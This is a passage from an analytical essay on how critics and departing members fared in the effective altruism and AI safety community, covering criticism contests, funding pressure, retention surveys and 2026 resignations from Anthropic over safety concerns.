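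The contest is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that the network punishes scepticism about AI risk, because an entrant could win the equivalent of a year's rent by arguing that the largest funder of AI safety was too worried.

The Centre for Effective Altruism ran a broader criticism contest in 2022, which attracted 341 entries and paid $120,000 to 31 of them. The top awards went to Bates, for a critique of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, and to Jennifer Lin, for a review of a forecast that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. The forecast estimated when AI would arrive partly by comparing the computing it needed with the computing done by brains.

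One losing entry, written under a pseudonym, warned that effective altruists had a blind spot about conflicts of interest and were taking political and ethical risks by accepting money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. According to *Doing EA Better*, a long anonymous critique from January 2023, the entry's author had feared for their career. Losing the contest was hardly a punishment, since 91% of entries lost, but it suggests that judges found it easier to reward improved quantitative analysis than a warning about a donor.

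*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), treats prize competitions as one of four places where this research community produces knowledge and recruits members. The others are online forums and career advice, forecasting, and safety research. On their account, even a prize for disagreement leads people to take up the community's questions and its ways of answering them. That would help explain why the winners disputed probabilities so freely. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure what happens to individual dissenters, so their study serves only as background here.

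### Warnings over a paper from England

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. Their main example was the "techno-utopian approach", which judges the severity of a catastrophe partly by the vast, technologically advanced future it would prevent. They wanted the field to include people with other values and to subject its policy advice to democratic decisions.

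In a December 2021 EA Forum post, also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described how colleagues had responded to the paper. The published version was the 28th. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of whom she and her co-author had chosen because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers argued respectfully and improved the paper. But she and her co-author also "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish, how funders would react and whether the people they criticised would be upset.

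According to Cremer, some senior scholars tried to stop the paper. They privately told her and Kemp that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether this was true.

The funders who replied said it was not. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, apologised for what had happened and offered to help fund serious criticism. A grantmaker called Nick wrote that he would not hold the paper against the pair or their institutions in any decision he made. Another commenter said that whoever had given the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds said the organisation was interested in paying for critiques.

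These assurances are good evidence that the funders did not want to punish Cremer and Kemp, but they came after the damage was done. The pressure was from colleagues guessing what funders would do, and someone can lose a mentor this way whether or not the guess is correct. Cremer did not report that any funder had refused her money because of the paper.

Some readers thought the problem was the paper's quality. A commenter called Rubi objected that it covered too much, relied more on assertion than argument, and skipped obvious counterarguments. Rubi also wrote that a field should not cut people off for challenging its dominant view but could reasonably stop funding consistently bad work. Cremer and Kemp took this as a hint that they deserved to lose funding. Rubi denied implying this and said the paper was well within acceptable limits. Others pointed out how hard it is for a funder to tell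 poor work from work whose conclusions it dislikes.

One of the passages Rubi called egregious questioned why selectively slowing some technologies was more feasible than banning them outright. That argument sounded careless in 2021, but it is now close to MIRI's own call for an international halt.

Cremer wrote in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that disagreeing with core assumptions had become exhausting. In a later comment on the Forum, posting as CarlaZoeC, she said she still did not spend time on the site. Her account had 1,276 karma. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* called for effective altruists to adopt Cremer's recommendations. She won a fair amount of public approval but lost relationships in private, and a comparison based only on scores would not show those losses.

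### Ten authors without names

About ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, wrote *Doing EA Better*. In more than 20,000 words, it attacked how the movement reasons, whom it funds and who makes its decisions. Most of the writers either had precarious jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while applying for more grants. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing future funding, careers and access to events.

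They thought the movement welcomed shallow critiques and resisted deep ones. A shallow critique might argue that effective altruists should rate a charity 12% higher, while a deep one might argue that they had chosen the wrong way to compare charities, or that a prominent person had too much power. Lin's and Bates's prizes fit this fairly well, but Karnofsky's 2012 post does not, because he attacked an institution's whole purpose and competence on the site where its supporters gathered.

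Few deep critiques received grants, grantmakers had similar backgrounds, and the authors had heard grantmakers dismiss scientific work because the people doing it did not share their values. From this, the authors inferred that funders would punish them. The reported dismissals are the most worrying evidence, though outsiders cannot check them. The shortage of funded critiques is weaker evidence, because critics who expect a refusal may not apply. It could then be true both that grantmakers have never turned down a good critique and that nobody ever funds one.

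Taylor recalled that a representative of an organisation that distributes other donors' money had told her that her group would be more likely to get funding if she wrote fewer "accusatory" posts. She was not sure she believed it, and wondered whether criticism might instead make her seem more important.

Readers' votes gave *Doing EA Better* a score of 261 on the Forum. The post had asked them to vote on whether it was useful rather than on whether they agreed. Its success did not persuade the writers to come forward. Under the name ConcernedEAs, they said they would probably stay anonymous until someone sent "costly signals" that deep criticism was safe, meaning actions that would be hard to fake. A grant to a named critic would qualify, but a promise in a comment would not. Anonymity also meant that none of them could list a widely read essay on a job application. *The number of burner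 accounts is too damn high* described the growing use of such accounts as a sign that the community was failing at something.

### Pressure to be less alarmed

Yudkowsky believes that money pushed people in the opposite direction, towards being less worried about AI than MIRI was. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that MIRI's funding would depend on the outlook represented by two Open Philanthropy reports. Cotra's report gave a median date for transformative AI about 30 years away, and Joe Carlsmith's put the risk of catastrophe at roughly 5%. He understood this to mean that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted money.

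He posted this on 20 December 2025 and invited people to prove him wrong. He asked whether anyone with shorter timelines and higher estimates of the danger had controlled substantial funding or publicity before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Evidence that Open Philanthropy had tolerated other views, hosted talks by dissenters or invited them to parties would not count. This test is demanding but sensible, because dissenters can be socially accepted and still have no say over funding.

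MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord replied that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford. In 2017 Ord had asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their forecasts for human-level AI without seeing each other's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six were within 18 years of the exercise, and the earliest and latest were 55 years apart. Yudkowsky's post had a score of 52, while MacAskill's reply had 77 and Ord's had 67.

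Ord's figures are strong evidence of what people in Oxford believed, but those people did not run Open Philanthropy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending had gone to projects aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and greater danger than the two reports suggested, because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Yudkowsky doubted that such grants did much good, since grantees would still tell the funder what it wanted to hear.

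Another commenter had worked on Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might take off. Its basic argument for faster progress had been in a spreadsheet since December 2021, but Open Philanthropy published the report only after a long review, by which time ChatGPT was out. So people inside the organisation had been developing the kind of view that Yudkowsky missed, though he could not have known this from outside.

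Open Philanthropy also recommended about $7.7 million for MIRI in 2020, the year of Cotra's report. A grant that large shows that Open Philanthropy did not require MIRI to agree with it, though MIRI might have received more if it had agreed. None of these replies establishes what somebody told Yudkowsky in person.

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, explained why he sounded less alarmed than Yudkowsky. He said that since 2010 his own reading of the arguments had been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. His overall view, which gave some weight to other people's opinions and to historical comparisons, was more agnostic. He attributed his difference from Yudkowsky far more to disagreement about how confident anyone could be about unfamiliar technology than to worries about what sounds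 respectable.

He was willing to publish both of the estimates that the survey proposed earlier would collect. Few junior grantees have done the same, so his openness is weak evidence of theirs. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy seemed happy to work with its critics, but that public criticism of its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, could well affect whether a grant went through.

### Insiders who turned against the plan

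Some of the sharpest doubts came from people who ran the network's buildings. In March 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure closed the Berkeley offices it had opened in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who ran the offices, published their messages explaining the decision to the users.

They doubted that helping the whole network grow was good for the world. Habryka did not think FTX was much of an exception to how the wider community treated honesty. He also worried that some safety research had sped up AI development. His main example was training models on people's ratings of their answers, which he thought had made the models easier to sell and so attracted investment.

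Habryka and Pace still regarded AI as extremely dangerous, but they rejected the assumption that a larger community of worried people would make it safer. They continued to run LessWrong afterwards. The immediate burden fell mostly on the people who had worked in the offices and now needed desks elsewhere. Unlike the critics in most of the cases above, who worried about what the owner of some resource might do, Habryka and Pace controlled the resource themselves.

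When Habryka criticised Open Philanthropy on the 2025 podcast, TimothyTelleenLawton invited the funder to record its own episode. Open Philanthropy sent a written response, which was read out at the end of the programme.

In 2025 Matthew Barnett left the forecasting group Epoch AI with two colleagues to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. People in AI safety publicly criticised the founders, and many in the network would regard speeding up automation as close to the opposite of their own goal. Barnett continued to argue on the EA Forum, where he replied to Yudkowsky by defending a median date of about 2045 for transformative AI, meaning software that could raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year. The comment had a score of 19, a mild reception for a date that many readers would have thought far too late. By then he had his own company, so his salary did not depend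 on a grantmaker's approval.

### What separates the cases

| Critic | Target | Dependence on the target | Place | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2012 | An institute and its plan | None | New York | Record score, and the director largely agreed |
| Cremer and Kemp, 2021 | The field's methods and leading figures | Field and institutions relied partly on the movement's money | England | Lost friends and mentors; funders promised not to retaliate |
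| Christiano, 2022 | Yudkowsky's arguments | None | Bay Area | Score of 898 |
| Contest winners, 2022–23 | Estimates and models | Varied | Various | Up to $50,000 for one essay |
| *Doing EA Better*, 2023 | Funders, leaders and ways of reasoning | Most relied on grants or were seeking them | Not disclosed | Score of 261, but the authors stayed anonymous |
| Habryka and Pace, 2023 | The value of the network's growth | Relied on its donors | Bay Area | Kept their positions |
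| Barnett, 2025 | The AI risk view and the case for caution | His company had its own investors | Bay Area | Public criticism |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | The largest funder | MIRI had received its grants | Bay Area | Rebuttals |

Dependence fits these results better than any other factor in the table. The critics who reported fear or serious losses needed money or goodwill from people close to their targets, while Karnofsky, Christiano and Barnett did not. Habryka and Pace are the main exception, since they relied on the network's donors and spoke anyway. Unlike a junior researcher on a one-year grant, they were well known and ran the site where much of the argument took place.

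Critics with high standing also tend to be independent, so a handful of cases is not enough to tell which of the two protected them. A useful comparison would be an unknown researcher with private savings who attacked the same people Cremer and Kemp did.

Whether the critic targets an institution or an argument seems to matter less. Karnofsky told donors not to support an institution and readers celebrated him for it, so criticising institutions is not always riskier. People who dispute a date or a probability seem to get into little trouble, though, which fits the earlier prediction that hardly anyone would end a friendship over timelines.

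Critics far from the Bay Area were not obviously better protected. Cremer and Kemp, who both worked in England, reported some of the heaviest losses. Universities there had their own small circles of mentors, reviewers and grantees, who worried about the same funders. None of the critics in the table reported that a landlord, housemate or partner had threatened them over their views on AI. These cases therefore support the idea that people hesitate to contradict whoever pays them, which is true in most professions, but add little evidence that shared houses or romances make people more hesitant.

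### Doubts that nobody published

The table leaves out anyone who kept quiet. Suppose 100 people have doubts, and 20 of them are secure enough to publish without much worry. All 20 publish, and two are penalised. The other 80 would each have a 50% chance of being penalised, so only four of them publish, and two are penalised. An observer would count four penalties among 24 dissenters, a rate of 17%, but if all 100 had published, 42 would have been penalised.

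The record can also overstate how often disagreement was penalised. People who lost a mentor over a disagreement have more reason to write about it than someone who argued at a Berkeley dinner for a later arrival of advanced AI and stayed on good terms with the other guests. Journalists and critics are also more likely to quote people who lost a mentor.

There is a little evidence of critics who stayed silent. Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk* that many effective altruists had privately thanked her and Kemp for a paper they would not have dared to write, and that some asked her not to link their names to its arguments. *Doing EA Better* was written by people who had mostly reached their criticisms separately and only later learned in conversation that others shared them, much as Kuran's account of preference falsification would predict.

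Some people who kept quiet were more alarmed about AI than their silence suggested. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy who wanted to take short timelines seriously. They insisted on confidentiality because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and ignore the warning that it was dangerous, not because they wanted to protect their jobs. Their views would not have appeared in public statements that year.

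Even Yudkowsky sometimes kept an objection to himself. In the same discussion he wrote that he had disliked the title of *AI 2027* because it would damage its authors' credibility once 2027 came, but had not bothered to object because he expected it to make no difference. One of the authors replied that they had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. That author had been arguing for a different title at the time, and his support would have helped.

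## Leaving the network: what people report losing and who drops out

A member who disagrees can leave instead of arguing. A hard departure would roughly begin with doubts about the cause or the people. She would then lose her job or her standing, see less and less of the friends who stay, and eventually build a life elsewhere. Few people who have talked publicly about leaving describe all of these steps, and some went through them in a different order.

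### What people gave up

Much of Qiaochu Yuan's loss came before he left the rationalist community. He told Huet that while he was part of it he quit a doctorate, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from old friends. He was giving up savings and outside friendships, which soften a loss in the earlier worked example.

Someone who expects AI to transform or end the world soon has little reason to finish a long degree or pay into a pension. This belief alone can therefore make leaving harder, even for someone who neither works nor lives with other members.

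In February 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced that Larissa Hesketh-Rowe had "agreed to step down" as chief executive after about a year in the post. *Announcing a change of leadership at CEA* (2019) warmly praises her earlier work there but gives no specific reason for her departure. Within months she had found work at Leverage Research, a neighbouring group, but it then broke up, and by November she was there explaining why.

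Hesketh-Rowe has described agreement about AI as a way to belong in effective altruism. If she is right, a member who stops believing that AI is dangerous could lose her place in the group well before she loses her job. But the Centre's notice does not link Hesketh-Rowe's departure to her views on AI. Her later job at Leverage may also have influenced how she remembers this, since Leverage was on poor terms with several effective altruist organisations.

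Max Dalton, who took over from her, gave up the same job in 2023 but kept his ties, staying on as an adviser. In *Transitioning to an advisory role*, Dalton (2023) wrote that he had loved building a team, but that from November 2022, when FTX collapsed, he had spent his time on journalists, lawyers and strategy, which he found very stressful.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand announced on Facebook that she was leaving effective altruism. About five months later, she and her friend Timothy Telleen-Lawton recorded a conversation, *Why I quit effective altruism, and why Timothy Telleen-Lawton is staying* (2024), in which he tried to persuade her to rejoin and she tried to persuade him to quit. He eventually agreed that leaving was right for her, but he wanted to put more effort into fixing the movement.

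Few of the harder departures described earlier were about whether AI is dangerous. Curzi feared her former colleagues at Leverage, Joseph objected to how men in the scene behaved, and Taylor objected to secrecy at MIRI. *Why I’m leaving* (2024), written under a pseudonym, comes closer to describing a departure over priorities. It describes "growing apart" from a community that had moved from concrete projects towards existential risk.

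In the comments on Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), one reader argued that people usually change what they do before they change what they value. A woman might move to another city for her husband's job, stop going to meetings because there are none there, and only later find that she cares less.

The same reader lost standing without leaving the network or disagreeing with anybody. She had recently had a baby, and other effective altruists kept assuming she no longer wanted a high-impact career. Nobody assumed this about the child's father, also an effective altruist. She pointed out that people often passed on opportunities informally, so anyone they believed had lost interest would stop hearing about them.

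### How many people drop out

Effective altruists call a gradual loss of altruistic motivation "value drift". Savoie, who had worked for four effective altruist organisations in four countries, made the first well-known estimate of it by following up 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement. All had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by running a group or pledging a tenth of their income. He grouped them by how committed they were, measured roughly by the share of income they donated.

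After five years, 9 of the 16 people at about 50% and 8 of the 22 at about 10% were still there. The other 21 of the 38, or 55%, had become noticeably less involved. Savoie found no single cause, though many had started work, moved, married or had children. He suspected the true rate was higher, because he tended to befriend dedicated people and lose touch with the others.

Savoie did not count a change of cause as drift. Someone who decided AI was harmless, left MIRI and gave the same share of her income to malaria nets would count as having stayed. His figures therefore can't show how often people abandon the AI risk view.

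Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, estimated retention from the annual surveys in two ways. The first found that only 16% of the 2015 respondents who gave an email address used the same one in the 2017 survey, but people change addresses or skip a year. The second compared the number of people who took an early survey with the number of 2018 respondents who said they had joined by then, which gave a retention rate of about 60% after four to five years. This can overstate retention, since people who joined early but missed the early survey can replace those who left in the 2018 count.

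Benjamin Todd, who ran 80,000 Hours, collected these estimates and added new ones in *More empirical data on value drift* (2020). He counted someone as having dropped out only if they had both stopped engaging with the community and left the kinds of work it considers most useful. He learned from Savoie that about three-quarters of those who left the 50% group had moved down to 10%, so only about 2 of the 16 had left altogether.

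| Group | People | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's 50% group | 16 | 5 years | 7 less involved, about 2 of whom dropped out |
| Savoie's 10% group | 22 | 5 years | 14 less involved |
| Centre for Effective Altruism's 2011 team | 17 | 9 years | 3 dropped out, 2 less involved |
| Speakers at a 2014 retreat | 24 | 6 years | 1 dropped out |
| Everyone else at that retreat | 45 | 6 years | About 9 dropped out |
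| Members who had pledged a tenth of their income | Not given | 5 years, projected from yearly losses | About 26% stopped |
| 2014 EA Survey respondents | About 1,500 | 4 years | About 40% gone from the survey |

It was hard to count who had left, even in a group of 17 people whom many others knew. After a commenter on Savoie's post first listed the 2011 team, one member stopped identifying with effective altruism, and another, whose whereabouts the commenter had not known, returned to work for the Centre.

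### Whether close ties predict staying

People with social ties in the movement are probably less likely to drop out. Todd estimated that 10% of the most engaged and socially integrated members would drop out or do less within five years, compared with 30% of people who were keen but not well integrated. He described these estimates as not especially robust, and they partly reflect his expectation, before looking at the figures, that having friends or colleagues in the movement would matter more than anything else.

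The 2014 retreat is the best evidence Todd had. If speakers and other attendees had been equally likely to leave, a gap this favourable to speakers would have arisen by chance about 7% of the time. However, 20 of the 24 speakers were working for effective altruist organisations in 2020, so nobody can tell whether their friends or their salaries kept them. Todd's definition of leaving also overlaps with lacking friends in the community, because a person with no friends there is already close to having "stopped engaging" with it.

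For *Retention in EA* (2021), West interviewed about 20 people whom colleagues at the Centre for Effective Altruism and other interviewees had recommended as knowledgeable about the subject. Twelve named friends or community as a reason people stay, seven named career benefits, and six named a wish to do good. The 2019 EA Survey let respondents choose up to three factors that kept them involved, and 43% chose personal contacts, far more than chose any other factor.

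Some people also leave because of these same ties. When West asked why people left, 11 interviewees said that people could not find a way to contribute, the most common reason. Five mentioned a poor cultural fit, four interpersonal conflict, and only one disagreement over which causes matter most. One interviewee thought that when a heavily involved person left, some personal conflict was nearly always part of the reason.

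Similarly, in the 2019 survey, 30% of respondents who knew someone who had left blamed bad experiences with other effective altruists, about as many as blamed a lack of interest in the ideas. Respondents were more likely to blame bad experiences, and less likely to blame lack of interest, when the person who left had been among the most engaged. But they were guessing at someone else's motives, and a falling-out may be easier to notice than a loss of belief.

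In 2019, 72% of respondents with more than ten contacts they could ask for a favour knew someone who had dropped out, so a well-connected member who is thinking of leaving can usually find someone to ask what it was like. That share is roughly what one would expect if one contact in ten had left, since a person with 12 contacts would then have a 72% chance of knowing at least one who had (1 − 0.9¹²).

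### Why staying is not evidence of being trapped

If Todd's two estimates are accurate, 10 of 100 well-integrated members will drop out or cut back within five years, compared with 30 of 100 equally keen members who have few friends in the movement. The 20 extra people who stay in the first group might privately think the work is pointless but fear losing their friends. Or they might enjoy the work more because they do it with people they like, or have heard good answers to doubts that the isolated members had to face alone.

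Expecting to stay may also lead people to form ties, because someone who plans to stay for decades has more reason to make friends and take a room in a group house. A retention rate can't distinguish these cases. It would help to ask members whether they would leave if they could keep their home, income and friends. Anyone who answered yes would be staying for the ties, but only some of them would be acting against their own judgement, since enjoying the company is a good reason to stay.

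People who agree with the movement's priorities are also more likely to expect to stay. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss found that 84.1% of respondents expected still to be involved in three years. Those who ranked longtermist causes, including AI risk, further above causes such as global poverty were more likely to expect to stay. The correlation was 0.29, so the ranking accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's answers. This fits Hesketh-Rowe's account of belonging, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people stay in a movement when they agree with what it does. In the 2024 survey, respondents' ranking of AI risk on its own made little difference to whether they expected to stay.

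### Satisfaction and trust after FTX

Todd's estimates assumed that the movement would carry on much as before, and he noted that it had not yet been through a major scandal. FTX collapsed two years later. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* recorded a small but significant fall in satisfaction, and about half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the community or its leaders.

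A year later, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed 398 people between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024 for *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (2024). Average satisfaction had fallen from 6.99 to 6.77 out of 10. About 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more engaged. Most respondents still trusted the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, but trusted the Centre noticeably less than the other two. Trust in the Centre and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly since 2022.

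The most common change in behaviour was to stop using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, which about 31% had done. Far fewer had stopped going to events (5.5%) or working on any EA projects (4.3%). Dropping the label is easy because a person can do it without telling her housemates or giving up her job.

Moss and colleagues also invited respondents to explain any dissatisfaction, and 304 did. About 16% of them (roughly 49 people) cited excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important reason, close to the 18% who cited scandals and the 20% who cited leadership. So a fair number of people object to the movement's emphasis on AI, will say so in a survey, and still remain in the movement. However, objecting to the emphasis is milder than thinking AI harmless, and the respondents came from across the movement, not just Berkeley.

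People who left in disgust were unlikely to answer the survey. Departures can also make a community look happier. If 100 members have an average satisfaction of 7 and ten who would score it 3 leave, the average among the remaining 90 rises to 7.4, although nobody's satisfaction has changed. The same caution applies to the full 2024 EA Survey, in which average satisfaction was back to 7.11.

### Churches, vegetarians and other comparisons

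Losing 20% of highly engaged members in five years is hard to judge without knowing what other groups lose. West spent a day looking for comparisons and published them in *Retention in EA—Part III*, but warned that he was not very happy with any of them.

He calculated a five-year dropout rate of 54% for teenagers who had been highly involved in the youth work of large Southern Baptist churches. For vegetarians the rate was 53% to 77%, which he corrected after a reader noticed that he had entered the yearly rates by mistake. For people who had signed up for Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights project in 1964, his estimates ranged from 15% to 51%, depending on whether they had gone and what counted as staying active.

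A commenter thought the church figure was unfair. West had calculated his five-year rate from the roughly 42% of the most committed teenagers who were no longer *highly* involved when surveyed, but only 8% had fallen below moderate involvement. Todd had counted people as staying if they did as little as keep a donation pledge, so the 8% was the better match. West replied that the researcher had found respondents through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, which would miss many who had left completely. Whether effective altruism looks better or worse than a Baptist church depends on which definition is used.

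The political scientist Ryan Burge discussed figures covering a much longer period on the podcast *The Burge Report*. Among Americans raised as mainline Protestants, 58% still belong to the tradition as adults, down from 76% in the 1970s. For conservative evangelicals the figure is 73%, down from 78%. But these people were born into their churches, whereas nearly everyone in the Bay Area network chose to join as an adult.

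West's comparisons leave out start-ups and academic laboratories, which would be closer matches to the Bay Area network. Start-up staff often work long hours beside friends for a goal they believe in. A doctoral student may depend on one supervisor for money, references and sometimes a visa. A church member may have most of her friends in the congregation but seldom gets her salary from it. Each of these settings only partly resembles the Bay Area network, so a researcher would need to compare the network with all three.

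The study would have to begin when people arrive. It would record who employs them, who holds their lease, whom they date and what they believe about AI, or about the company's product or the church's doctrine. Five years later the researcher would contact everyone again, especially those who had left, and ask how long they took to find work and how many old friends they still saw. This would measure what people lose by leaving more directly than a dropout rate, which can be low either because leaving is painful or because members enjoy life in the group.

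### Resigning because a company is not worried enough

The best-known departures of 2026 went in the opposite direction from the doubter's. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post in which he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. He thought researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

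The next day Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that people had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but that this time key staff who remained had endorsed the warning.

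Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He had planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. Curzi's essay had similarly led Taylor to publish an account sooner.

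Coxon and Benton gave up their jobs because they took the AI risk view more seriously than they thought their employers did. That view helped qualify Benton for his next job, and a senior former colleague publicly agreed with Coxon within a day. A researcher who resigned because she thought the danger was exaggerated could expect neither benefit. Coxon's and Benton's departures show that people can leave a leading company and keep the respect of some who stay, but they are weak evidence of what people lose by giving up the belief that Coxon, Benton and Hubinger share.

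A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow. He addressed his letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. Here a professional tie was a reason to leave a job, though such ties can also make leaving harder. A former student who doesn't want to let her colleagues down may also worry that staying would disappoint her old supervisor.

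Bengio admitted that he had once played down colleagues' warnings because he loved his life's work and could not face the idea that it might do harm. Someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, and begins to suspect that it was never likely, could similarly be tempted to play down her doubts. Even if all her friends promised to stand by her, she would have to face the possibility that much of her effort had been unnecessary.
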